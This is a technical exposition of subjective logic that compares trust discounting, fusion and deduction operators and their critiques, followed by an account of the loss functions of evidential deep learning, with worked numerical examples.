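Subjective logic separates trust in someone's ability to do a job from trust in their advice, which the Beta system runs together. *Trust discounting* concerns advice. A has an opinion (bₜ, dₜ, uₜ) that B's advice is reliable, B reports an opinion (bᴮ, dᴮ, uᴮ) about some proposition, and A has to work out what to believe. The usual rule is:

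b = bₜ·bᴮ

d = bₜ·dᴮ

u = dₜ + uₜ + bₜ·uᴮ

If A's trust in B is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and B reports (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), A ends up with (0.72, 0.04, 0.24). Whatever A doesn't positively trust becomes uncertainty. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope (2006), in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, call this rule uncertainty-favouring and compare it with two others. The *opposite-belief-favouring* rule assumes that a distrusted source consistently recommends the reverse of the truth, so A's distrust turns B's disbelief into belief:

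b = bₜ·bᴮ + dₜ·dᴮ

d = bₜ·dᴮ + dₜ·bᴮ

u = uₜ + (bₜ + dₜ)·uᴮ

The *base-rate-sensitive* rule multiplies B's belief and disbelief by A's projected trust, bₜ + aₜ·uₜ, instead of by bₜ alone. The table applies all three to the same report from B, with a base rate of trust of 0.5:

| A's trust in B | Uncertainty-favouring | Opposite-belief-favouring | Base-rate-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly trusts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) | (0.725, 0.13, 0.145) | (0.765, 0.0425, 0.1925) |
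| Mostly distrusts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.09, 0.005, 0.905) | (0.13, 0.725, 0.145) | (0.135, 0.0075, 0.8575) |
| Knows nothing (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.45, 0.025, 0.525) |

The rules differ most when A distrusts B. The opposite-belief-favouring rule turns B's strong belief into strong disbelief for A, which makes sense only if B consistently lies. Jøsang and his co-authors doubt that the rule is meaningful for chains of more than two links, since the enemy of an enemy's enemy need not be an enemy.

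The example used to motivate the base-rate-sensitive rule is a visitor to a town known for its honest citizens, who asks the first person they meet for a good car mechanic. Under the uncertainty-favouring rule, the visitor learns nothing from the answer, because they have no evidence about this particular person. But the base-rate-sensitive rule can produce too much confidence. If the base rate of honesty is 0.99 and the stranger is certain of the answer, the visitor ends up with a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01, despite knowing nothing about the stranger personally. The paper suggests using the base-rate-sensitive rule only for the last link in a chain, and describes the uncertainty-favouring rule as the safe choice.

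Jøsang later adopted projected trust himself. In *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (2015), Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller apply it to opinions with any number of answers. For a single proposition, their rule is the base-rate-sensitive rule of 2006, but they call it "uncertainty-favouring", the earlier name for the rule that uses belief alone. The name therefore doesn't identify the formula. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still gives the belief-only formula as the discounting operator. Subjective-logic trust has also been applied beyond relations between people. The *PaTAS* framework (2025) propagates opinions made up of trust, distrust and uncertainty through a neural network.

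It is hard to tell which rule is right. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller concede that trust discounting has no benchmark, because nothing in the physical world behaves like trust passed from one person to another. The belief-only rule is at least cautious over long chains. With a belief of 0.8 at each of three links, B's original 0.9 falls to 0.46.

### Networks and double counting

In a network, the same information can reach someone by several routes. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope show how this could produce what they call mass hysteria. A holds the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) about some claim, which corresponds to seven observations for it and one against, and tells six other people, B to G. Each of them also hears from everyone earlier in the alphabet and trusts every source to the same degree, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). If they all fuse these reports as if they were independent and pass on the result, G arrives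 at (0.76, 0.11, 0.13). G is then more confident than A, with the equivalent of about 13 observations when only eight exist. If G had listened to A alone, G's opinion would have been (0.49, 0.07, 0.44).

Fusing chains that share a link causes a subtler problem, because it uses the trust in that link more than once. If A knows C and D only through B, both chains rely on A's trust in B, even if C and D made separate observations.

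Jøsang's trust network analysis avoids double counting by requiring a *canonical form*, an expression for the network in which every link appears only once. Many networks have no such form, so the method removes the most uncertain paths until the remaining network has one. In *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, Jøsang and Bhuiyan tested whether this loses useful information. They compared it with *edge splitting*, which keeps all the paths and divides a shared link into several separate ones. They found that the two methods produced equal results in their simulation and concluded that removing paths does no harm.

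That is reassuring about the shortcut, but two methods built on the same operators can agree without either being accurate. Both methods must also break any loop, such as two people who vouch for each other, by removing links. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object that this discards the information in those links.

### Evidence-based subjective logic

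Škorić and colleagues trace the trouble to a mismatch between two operators. Cumulative fusion adds evidence, but discounting multiplies beliefs, which has a strange effect on the evidence. In the example above, B's opinion of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) corresponds to 36 observations for the proposition and two against. A's discounted opinion of (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) corresponds to six observations for and a third of an observation against. If B had made a million observations, all favourable, A would still receive the equivalent of only eight.

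The mismatch also makes the result depend on the order of discounting and fusion, although the same evidence should give the same result in either order. In their example, Alice's trust in Bob is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Bob studies the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and reaches the opinion (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and new experiments on Tuesday give him (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). If Alice discounts each day's opinion and then fuses them, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345). If Bob fuses them first and Alice discounts the result, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449).

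Their alternative, *evidence-based subjective logic*, discounts the evidence itself. A chooses a fraction g between 0 and 1 that depends on how much A trusts B, and multiplies both of B's counts by it. In terms of masses:

b = g·bᴮ / (g·(bᴮ + dᴮ) + uᴮ)

u = uᴮ / (g·(bᴮ + dᴮ) + uᴮ)

If g is A's belief that B is reliable, which is 0.8, then B's 36 and 2 observations become 28.8 and 1.6, and A's opinion is (0.889, 0.049, 0.062). Alice's opinion about chocolate is now (0.359, 0.513, 0.128) in either order. Shared links are no longer a problem, because trust only scales the evidence and adds none. The final witnesses' observations still have to be independent.

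The method can also handle loops by repeating the calculation until the opinions stop changing. Škorić and colleagues prove that the evidence can't grow without limit, but not that the calculation always settles. They tried it on data from Tribler, a file-sharing program, with 10,364 users in 200 groups. With g equal to belief, the calculation settled after 47 rounds. With the usual discounting rule, it had not met their stopping criterion after 1,000. They acknowledge that this tests only whether the method is practical, since nobody knows the users' true reliability.

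In a test on an artificial network, the last of seven users had ten observations for a proposition and 90 against. Under the usual rule in canonical form, evidence worth only 0.3 of an observation reached the first user. Raising the 90 to 900 should have multiplied the negative evidence reaching the first user by ten, but that evidence rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. Under the new rule, it rose from 37 to 375.

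But the same test exposes a weakness, because doubts about the intermediate users barely affected the outcome. The first user's belief in the second was only 0.57, and the second's belief in the third only 0.59, but the third had 500 good experiences with each of the next two. Scaling 500 down by about half still leaves over 250, which is enough for nearly complete trust. A half-trusted person can therefore pass on near-certainty by claiming enough evidence. Škorić and colleagues warn that an indirect opinion close to full belief can overwhelm direct experience, and they leave attacks on the system to future work.

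The better rule depends on why A doubts B. If B is honest but some of B's observations never reach A or prove unusable, scaling the evidence is sensible. If B may have invented everything, A should trust a million reports little more than a hundred, and the usual rule's limit of eight observations is a useful safeguard. The new rule leaves the choice of g open. Škorić and colleagues tried belief and its square root, and mention projected trust as another option. They also tried making g proportional to the good experiences with B. The order of operations then never matters, but this choice ignores bad experiences and lost almost all the evidence in their test.

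### Wang and Singh's measure of certainty

The uncertainty mass u takes no account of conflict in the evidence. Wang and Singh, in *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System*, consider software agents that look for trustworthy service providers by asking one another for referrals, with no central authority. Their measure of certainty takes both the amount of evidence and the conflict within it into account. It starts from the density h of Beta(r+1, s+1) and measures how far this curve departs from the flat one:

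c = ½ ∫ |h(p) − 1| dp, for p from 0 to 1

Certainty c is 0 without evidence and approaches 1 as the curve narrows, and 1 − c takes the place of u.

| Evidence for / against | u with W = 2 | 1 − c | Standard deviation of the Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.167 | 0.28 | 0.077 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.167 | 0.48 | 0.120 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.167 | 0.55 | 0.139 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.020 | 0.24 | 0.049 |

The last column supports their approach. Ten unanimous observations determine a probability more precisely than ten divided ones, and 1 − c reflects this, whereas u doesn't. But a low certainty could mean either that there are few observations or that they conflict. Someone deciding whether to collect more data needs to know which, and can read it directly from u. Using c also removes the simple conversion between masses and counts, so recovering the evidence from an opinion requires a numerical search.

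### Revising trust when sources disagree

Strong disagreement between two sources is itself evidence that at least one of them is unreliable. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller propose lowering A's trust in both B and C in such cases, before fusing their reports. Their method first discounts each report and then measures the conflict between the results. For a yes-or-no question, the degree of conflict is the difference between the two projected probabilities, multiplied by (1 − u) for each opinion. Vague opinions can therefore differ a good deal without causing much conflict. Each source takes a share of the blame equal to its own u divided by the sum of both. Multiplying this share by the degree of conflict gives a fraction k, and A's trust becomes:

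b = bₜ·(1 − k)

d = dₜ + (1 − dₜ)·k

u = uₜ·(1 − k)

Suppose A's trust in both B and C is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). B reports (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and C reports (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). With all base rates at 0.5 and projected trust as the discount, A derives (0.765, 0.0425, 0.1925) from B's report and (0.0425, 0.765, 0.1925) from C's. The projected probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14, and the degree of conflict is 0.72 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.47. The conflict is attributed equally to B and C, so k is 0.24 and A's trust in each falls to (0.61, 0.31, 0.08).

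Trust revision is not recommended when both sources could be right, for instance because they observed a changing system at different times or drew small random samples. Even when one source must be wrong, the method can't identify which one. It reduces trust more in the more uncertain source, so a confident liar loses less trust than a hesitant honest witness.

In their simulation, they measured how strongly the revision of an adviser correlated with the error in that adviser's advice. The correlation was 0.33 for two advisers of random quality. It rose to 0.77 when a bad adviser, right 10% of the time, disagreed with one right 90% of the time. For the good adviser in such a pair, the correlation was −0.05, so the revisions were mildly counterproductive.

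## Objections to subjective logic as a calculus

Some critics of subjective logic reject its foundations, while others accept them but doubt that its operators produce the right amount of uncertainty. The broadest attack on the foundations comes from Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, who work on Dempster-Shafer theory. In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (2014), they dispute the definition of an opinion, the fusion rule and the link with Beta distributions, and conclude that they cannot recommend the method for combining information.

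### Opinions as belief intervals

In Dempster and Shafer's theory, the *belief* in a proposition is the total mass that supports it, and its *plausibility* is the total mass that doesn't contradict it. These two numbers form an interval, which runs from 0.10 to 0.60 for an opinion with b = 0.10, d = 0.40 and u = 0.50. Dezert and colleagues point out that the interval determines all three masses, and that Shafer had already defined disbelief under the name "doubt".

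The critics are right that the masses are an existing idea under a new name, but renaming them is not an error. The base rate also adds information to the interval. The critics suggest replacing it with a probability inside the interval, which carries the same information as long as u is above zero. The base rate is more convenient when evidence arrives, because it stays fixed while b, u and the projected probability change.

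Their objection to how Jøsang originally chose base rates is more serious. He used the *relative atomicity* of a proposition, which is the share of the possible answers that it covers, so one answer out of three has an atomicity of 1/3. This causes trouble under *coarsening*, which reduces a question with many answers to one with two. Their example has three answers and the following masses:

| Set | A | B | C | A or B | A or C | B or C | A, B or C |
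|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The usual way to get a single probability is to divide each mass equally among the members of its set. A then receives 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30. If we coarsen the question to whether A is true, the belief is 0.10, the disbelief is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.40, and the remaining 0.50 is uncertain. With an atomicity of 1/3, the probability of A is 0.10 + 0.50/3 = 0.267. The results differ because A should get half of the mass on "A or B" and "A or C" and only a third of the mass on all three answers, but coarsening combines these masses and gives A a third of the total.

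Jøsang proposed two repairs. One raises the base rate of A to 0.4, which restores the probability of 0.30 but makes the base rate depend on the evidence. The other, his "normal" model, keeps the base rate at 1/3 and turns some of the uncertainty into belief or disbelief. Dezert and colleagues find no serious justification for the normal model and offer an alternative based on Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. Merging B and C lowers the entropy from 1.571 to 0.881 bits, so their method multiplies the uncertainty mass by the ratio of the new entropy to the old, 0.561.

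| Opinion that A is true | b | d | u | Base rate | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.267 |
| Adjusted base rate | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Normal model | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Entropy model | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 1/3 | 0.30 |

A defender can supply the missing justification. Given a base rate of 1/3 and a probability of 0.30, an uncertainty mass above 0.45 would push the disbelief below 0.40. The normal model therefore keeps as much uncertainty as it can without discarding any belief or disbelief. The entropy model has a worse problem, because it creates belief and disbelief out of complete ignorance. If nothing is known about the three answers, it gives the opinion (0.14, 0.28, 0.58) that A is true, whereas the normal model leaves that opinion vacuous.

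The example shows that atomicity is a poor base rate after coarsening. But the problem arises only if intermediate sets such as "A or B" have mass. In a multinomial opinion, all uncommitted mass belongs to the full set of answers, so merging answers and adding their base rates doesn't change any projected probability. Evidential networks output multinomial opinions, so this objection doesn't affect them.

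Dezert and colleagues also object to fusing opinions that have different base rates. Atomicity depends only on the list of answers, so they argue that sources with different atomicities must be considering different lists. That would follow if base rates were always atomicities, but two physicians can consider the same two answers, infected and not infected, and still disagree about how common the disease is.

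### Agreement between sources

Dezert and colleagues object to how cumulative fusion treats agreement between two sources. The product of the sources' masses counts in favour of a proposition when one source supports it and the other is uncommitted, but not when both support it. They call this "totally illogical", since both combinations support the proposition.

Whether they are right depends on what a belief mass represents. If masses represent counts, omitting the product is not a mistake, because including it would add observations that nobody made, as Dempster's rule did for sources A and B earlier. Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues make this argument in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2013) to defend cumulative fusion, which adds up the sources' independent observations and includes the prior only once.

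Suppose instead that each source is an alarm that works with probability 0.5 and gives a meaningless signal when it is broken. If both alarms go off, the probability that at least one works, and so that the proposition has real support, is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Dempster's rule gives this answer if we represent each alarm as the opinion (0.5, 0, 0.5), whereas cumulative fusion gives 0.667. The objection fails for opinions built from counts, but it is a good reason not to use cumulative fusion on masses that express the reliability of a source.

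### Three mappings to the Beta distribution

The link between opinions and Beta distributions has changed over the years, and Dezert and colleagues ask which version is correct. They list three formulas for the first parameter, α, while the second parameter has the same form in each version. The table applies each formula to the opinion (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) with a base rate of 0.9, whose projected probability is 0.817.

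| Version | α | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 + b/u | Beta(5, 2) | 0.714 |
| 2003–2004 | 2a + 2b/u | Beta(9.8, 2.2) | 0.817 |
| 2013 book draft, with W = 2 | 1 + W·b/u | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 |

The mean must equal the projected probability, and only the second version meets this requirement, so it is the right mapping. Subjective logic now uses it, with W in place of 2. The third version agrees with it when W = 2 and the base rate is one half, so the two conflict less than the critics suggest. The publications are still inconsistent, and anyone who takes a formula from an old paper should check it.

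Another objection is that the two ends of an interval can't determine the whole shape of a density. This doesn't apply when the opinion comes from counts, since the counts and the prior determine the density. But when an expert states an opinion directly, the Beta shape and the prior weight are extra assumptions that nothing the expert said supports.

### Bounds or estimates

Belief and plausibility in Shafer's theory are usually interpreted as lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability. Jøsang rejects this interpretation. Dezert and colleagues quote him as arguing that belief functions can only estimate a probability, because nobody can determine the probability of a real event, or bounds on it, with certainty. They call this view unconventional and disputable, since the bounds follow mathematically once the masses are known.

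For opinions built from counts, Jøsang is right. Ten successes in ten trials give a belief of 0.833 with W = 2, but an event with a true chance of 0.8 occurs in all ten trials about 11% of the time. In those cases the belief is higher than the chance it is supposed to bound from below. Eight successes and two failures give the interval from 0.667 to 0.833, but the corresponding distribution, Beta(9, 3), has only about 49% of its probability inside that interval.

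The interval bounds the projected probability, which goes from b to b + u as the base rate goes from 0 to 1. It therefore contains every estimate that people could reach with the same evidence and prior weight W but different base rates. This can be useful to know, but the interval depends on W and gives little information about how far the estimate is from the truth.

In other cases, the masses do set bounds. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, of which one is known to be red, four are known not to be, and five are hidden. The chance of drawing red must be between 0.1 and 0.6, which matches the opinion (0.10, 0.40, 0.50). A Beta distribution would be wrong here because it gives some probability to values outside these limits. The dispute over bounds therefore arises from the same ambiguity as the dispute over fusion. Jøsang's reading fits evidence from repeated trials, while Shafer's fits partial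 knowledge of a fixed set of possibilities.

### Too much uncertainty after deduction

Even when every input comes from counts, an operator can compute the correct mean for a distribution but the wrong variance. For example, when nothing is known about the condition, deduction assigns the highest uncertainty its constraints allow. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the resulting uncertainty, u, no longer corresponds to the variance of the probability it describes.

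Their alternative calculates that variance exactly. Let p be the chance of the condition, q the chance of the conclusion if the condition holds, and r its chance otherwise. If the three are independent, the variance of the conclusion's probability is:

E[p²]·Var(q) + E[(1−p)²]·Var(r) + Var(p)·(E[q] − E[r])²

The method then picks the Beta distribution with this variance and the correct mean m. Its strength is S = m(1−m)/variance − 1, and u is W/S as usual. In the earlier example of snow and the late train, standard deduction gave the opinion (0.40, 0.21, 0.39), and variance matching gives (0.51, 0.32, 0.16). Both opinions have a projected probability of 0.595, but the first implies a standard deviation of 0.198, while the exact value is 0.134.

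Kaplan and colleagues tested the methods on simulated observations. They set the chance of the conclusion to 0.8 if the condition held and 0.1 if it didn't, and varied the chance of the condition from 0 to 1. They ran 100 simulations per setting. Each simulated agent saw ten observations of the condition and 100 for each conditional probability. Both methods gave identical estimates, so their average errors were the same. But standard deduction predicted larger errors than occurred, while variance matching predicted their size accurately.

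The objection holds, but the remedy is a closed formula within subjective logic and needs no simulation. Its one limitation is that it raises S, and so understates the spread, when the exact variance is so large that a belief mass would become negative. Too much uncertainty may be safer than too little for a single conclusion, as a defender could argue, but it makes u misleading when an analyst compares that conclusion with an opinion based directly on counts.

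Variance matching also doesn't settle whether agents should fuse their opinions before or after deduction. Suppose agent A is certain that the condition holds but knows nothing about what follows from it, and agent B knows exactly what follows but nothing about the condition. If they fuse their opinions first and then apply deduction, they can be certain of the conclusion. If each applies deduction first, both reach a vacuous opinion, and fusing the two gives another vacuous opinion. Applying deduction first can also produce too much certainty. If many agents rely on the same conditional opinions, fusing their conclusions drives u towards zero, as if each agent had tested those conditionals independently. In a simulation where 100 agents applied deduction before fusing, standard deduction usually produced smaller errors than variance matching when the base rate was wrong. A more accurate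 spread for each agent therefore didn't guarantee a better combined estimate.

### How accurate multiplication is

Jøsang himself took part in the most direct test of the multiplication operator. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018), Zennaro, Ivanovska and Jøsang drew pairs of opinions at random and compared the operator's result with the distribution obtained by multiplying up to 100,000 samples from the two opinions' Beta distributions. They repeated this 100 times. The operator's distribution overlapped with the simulated one by about 90% on average, though the overlap varied considerably between pairs. A Beta distribution with the exact mean and variance of the product reached about 95%.

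For two vacuous opinions with base rates of one half, which Jøsang had treated as the worst case, the overlap was again about 90%. Randomly chosen pairs did about as badly on average. Some of the poorer fits occurred near the ends of the scale, and the error grew slightly as the number of opinions rose from two to five.

An overlap of 90% may be good enough for many purposes, but the more accurate Beta distribution takes no more computation, because the mean and variance of a product are easy to compute. This weakens the usual defence of the operator, which is that exact products are hard to compute. Zennaro and colleagues conclude that this Beta distribution is the best choice on average when computing power is limited. They also note that subjective logic has no general bound on its errors, whereas the error of a simulation can be controlled.

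Matching the variance everywhere still has a drawback. For the two vacuous opinions, the product has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 7/144. The matching Beta distribution, with W = 2 and a base rate of 1/4, corresponds to the opinion (0.075, 0.225, 0.70), so u has fallen from 1 to 0.70 even though nobody has observed anything. The standard operator keeps u at 1 but overstates the spread. With a fixed prior weight, u can't represent both the lack of evidence and the spread of the result, so defenders have to choose which of the two it should represent.

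### Alternative operators for trust

Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, propose replacing trust discounting and fusion. They start from requirements they consider intuitive. If a source is certain of a claim, the listener's opinion about the claim should equal their trust in the source. If the source is completely uncertain, the listener should be too. Belief in the claim should never exceed belief in the source. Fusion should average the resulting opinions, giving more trusted sources more weight.

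None of Jøsang's operators meets all the requirements, but some of the requirements are questionable. If A's trust in B is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and B is certain of a claim, the belief-only discounting rule gives A the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2). Under the first requirement, A's opinion would be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which turns distrust of B into evidence against the claim. That is reasonable for a sensor whose failures produce the wrong answer, but not for a witness who is guessing. The averaging requirement also rules out adding up independent observations.

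The new discounting operators treat an opinion as a point in the triangle and project it into the region where belief doesn't exceed trust. Cerutti and colleagues tested them in simulated networks of 50 agents, each of which told the truth with its own fixed probability. Each agent first questioned its neighbours between 2 and 29 times. An explorer then used their reports to judge agents it didn't know directly. The experiment included 1,250 such explorations. Cerutti and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between the explorer's estimate and the agent's true probability of honesty.

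By that measure, the best new operator had a median error of 0.141, compared with 0.144 for Jøsang's operators. The other three new operators did slightly worse than Jøsang's. The reported 5% improvement for the best operator comes from a statistical comparison of ranks, and its median error was only about 2% lower.

A second measure, the distance between the whole opinion and an ideal one with no uncertainty, gave medians of 0.415 and 0.585. This result seems far more favourable, but the measure rewards confidence even when it is unjustified. If an agent is honest 70% of the time, the ideal opinion is (0.7, 0.3, 0). An explorer who admits to knowing nothing is at a distance of 1.26 from it, while one who is certain that the probability is 0.3 is at only 0.57. The best new operator also passes on a source's complete disbelief without any discount, however little the listener trusts the source.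 The experiment gives little reason to abandon the older operators.

### What a Bayesian gains

A Bayesian who uses Beta distributions can store a prior and two counts, which contain everything in a binomial opinion. Bayes' rule gives the same results as cumulative fusion and the same projected probabilities as abduction. For multiplication and deduction, the Bayesian can calculate the exact mean and variance or simulate the full distribution.

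An opinion does make it easy to see how much of a probability comes from evidence and how much from the base rate. The prior and the counts also show this, but a mean and a standard deviation don't. Belief on sets of answers is also compact. If an observer can tell only that a ball is red or green, a Bayesian multiplies the density by the sum of those two probabilities. After several such observations, the result is a mixture of many Dirichlet distributions. A hyper-opinion needs just one extra belief mass, but it leaves out detail that the mixture keeps.

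This Bayesian therefore sees subjective logic as a readable notation with some fast approximations. When its answers differ from those of an exact calculation on the same assumptions, the Bayesian trusts the exact calculation more.

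## Training a network to output evidence

The opinions so far came from counts or from someone's judgement. An image classifier has neither, because each new image appears only once and nobody has counted how often that exact image turned out to show a 3 or a 5. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposed training a neural network to estimate the counts from the image. Five years earlier, Sensoy and Kaplan had helped to develop the variance-matching alternative to subjective logic's deduction operator.

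### Replacing softmax

They criticize softmax for having no output for "I do not know". To illustrate this, they trained LeNet, a small network for reading digits, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then gradually rotated an image of a 1. The softmax network classified it correctly at small angles, but as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probabilities for both wrong answers. The evidential version of the same network lowered its class probabilities and raised its uncertainty mass u once the rotation passed about 50 degrees.

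A softmax network could in principle respond to a strange image with ten equal probabilities, but ordinary training doesn't train it to. The usual loss is the *cross-entropy*, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so minimising it only favours high values of p on the training images. Sensoy and colleagues point out that this is maximum likelihood estimation, which yields a single estimate of the probabilities without a variance.

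The change to the network is small. An evidential network keeps every layer up to the final scores and then applies a function that never returns a negative number. Sensoy and colleagues suggest ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves the others alone. The results are the evidence eₖ for each of the K classes. With uniform base rates and a prior weight of K, the mapping from evidence to opinions becomes:

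αₖ = eₖ + 1

bₖ = eₖ / S

u = K / S

In the paper's example, a network with ten classes starts with no evidence, so u = 1 and all ten Dirichlet parameters equal 1. After some training, it assigns a belief of 0.8 to the first class and 0 to the others, which leaves u = 0.2. The Dirichlet strength S is therefore 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the first class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The parameters are 41 for that class and 1 for each of the others, and the projected probability of the first class is 41/50 = 0.82.

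The best argument for this output is that it ties confidence to the amount of evidence. To give one of ten classes a probability of 0.99, an evidential network needs at least 890 units of evidence for that class, which lowers u to 0.011. A softmax network only needs one score to be 6.8 higher than the other nine, however low all ten scores are. If u is 0.5, no class can have a probability above 0.55, so the evidential network can't report high confidence and high uncertainty together.

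Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, consider this the most important part of the method. They argue that the constant added to each class's evidence preserves information about the overall level of the scores, which softmax loses. The constant also lets u contribute to the probability of the correct class, so training pushes the network less strongly toward high certainty when it has little evidence. When they replaced softmax with projected probabilities in otherwise ordinary losses, detection of unfamiliar images improved by more than 4%.

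### Three candidate losses

The training data give the correct class of each image, but no correct value for the evidence or for u. The network has to learn these indirectly, from a loss that measures how well its whole Dirichlet distribution fits the label. Sensoy and colleagues considered three. If c is the correct class, they are:

- the negative log of the *marginal likelihood*, ln S − ln α_c;
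- the expected cross-entropy, ψ(S) − ψ(α_c);
- the expected squared error, the sum over all classes of E[(yₖ − pₖ)²], where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The first loss is the ordinary cross-entropy applied to the projected probability α_c/S. Bayesians also call a marginal likelihood "evidence", but Gao and colleagues warn that this is unrelated to the evidence an evidential network outputs. The second loss averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution of class probabilities. In its formula, ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. When α_c and S are whole numbers, ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) is the sum 1/α_c + … + 1/(S−1). The third loss averages the squared distance between the probabilities and the label over the same distribution.

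If the network outputs evidence of 4, 1 and 0 for a training image whose correct class is the first of three, the parameters are (5, 2, 1). Then S = 8, u = 0.375, and the projected probabilities are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The first loss is ln(8/5) = 0.470, the second is 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 = 0.510, and the third is 0.278.

Sensoy and colleagues chose the third loss because the other two produced excessively high belief masses and less stable performance in their trials. They left the theoretical explanation to future work, but part of it is probably how much each loss rewards additional evidence. With ten classes and no evidence for the wrong ones, raising the evidence for the correct class from 40 to 80 lowers each of the first two losses by about 0.09, but the expected squared error by only 0.03. Training on squared error therefore pushes the network less strongly to add evidence for an image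 it already classifies correctly.

### Error, variance and misleading evidence

The expected squared error also has a convenient form. Multiplying out the square for one class gives

E[(yₖ − pₖ)²] = yₖ² − 2yₖ·E[pₖ] + E[pₖ²]

The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so E[pₖ²] = E[pₖ]² + Var(pₖ). Writing mₖ = αₖ/S for the mean and inserting the variance of a Dirichlet distribution gives

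E[(yₖ − pₖ)²] = (yₖ − mₖ)² + mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(S + 1)

The first term is the error of the projected probability, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution around it. In the example, the error is 0.375² + 0.25² + 0.125² = 0.219. The three values of mₖ(1 − mₖ) add up to 0.531, and dividing by 9 gives a variance of 0.059.

This loss alone doesn't stop a network from producing evidence for the wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that treats a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. If only a few images of a 6 contain the same circle, reducing the evidence for 0 whenever a circle appears raises the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the network keeps producing the misleading evidence. Sensoy and colleagues can accept this as long as the network still classifies the 6 correctly. If it doesn't, they want its total evidence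 to shrink to zero, so that u = 1.

They therefore add a penalty. It first sets the parameter of the correct class to 1, which removes the evidence for that class and leaves only the misleading evidence. It then measures how far the resulting distribution is from the flat Dirichlet distribution. The measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If α̃ₖ are the modified parameters and S̃ is their sum, the penalty is

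KL = ln[Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) · Γ(α̃₁) ⋯ Γ(α̃_K))] + Σ (α̃ₖ − 1)·[ψ(α̃ₖ) − ψ(S̃)]

where Γ is the gamma function, with Γ(n) = (n−1)! for whole numbers. In the example, (5, 2, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1). The first term is ln 3 = 1.099. Only the second class contributes to the sum, and its contribution is ψ(2) − ψ(4) = −(1/2 + 1/3) = −0.833. The penalty is therefore 0.265.

The penalty is multiplied by the regulariser weight λ, which is t/10 in epoch t (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and stays at 1 from the tenth epoch on. The weight starts small because the network misclassifies many images early in training, and a full-strength penalty might push it to output no evidence for them before it can learn to recognise them. For the example image, the total loss would be 0.304 in the first epoch, 0.410 in the fifth and 0.543 from the tenth on.

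The table shows how three changes to the parameters would affect the loss at full weight:

| Parameters | Change | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | none | 0.219 | 0.059 | 0.265 | 0.543 |
| (6, 2, 1) | one more unit of evidence for the correct class | 0.173 | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.488 |
| (5, 1, 1) | no misleading evidence | 0.122 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.179 |
| (10, 4, 2) | every parameter doubled | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.794 | 1.044 |

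Removing the single unit of misleading evidence helps far more than adding one for the correct class. The penalty applies here even though the network already gives the correct class the highest probability. Chen and colleagues point out that it acts on every training image, not only the misclassified ones, which goes beyond its stated purpose.

When the network outputs no evidence for the correct class of an image, removing evidence from the leading wrong class lowers both the squared error and the penalty. If training succeeds, little evidence remains for any class and u is close to 1. The network is supposed to learn to output high uncertainty in this way, without any training examples labelled "unknown".

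### What the three propositions guarantee

Sensoy and colleagues prove three propositions about the loss for a single training example:

1. For every class, the variance term is smaller than the error term.
2. The error falls when the correct class gains evidence and rises when it loses evidence.
3. The error falls when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some of it.

Training depends on how the error and variance terms change, not on which is larger, so the first proposition does not show that training puts fitting the labels ahead of reducing the variance, as Sensoy and colleagues take it to. In the last row of the table, doubling every parameter leaves the error unchanged and nearly halves the variance, so the squared-error loss falls from 0.278 to 0.250 although the predictions are no better. This contradicts their statement that the loss shrinks the variance by adding evidence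 only when this improves the fit. The penalty is needed to discourage the doubling.

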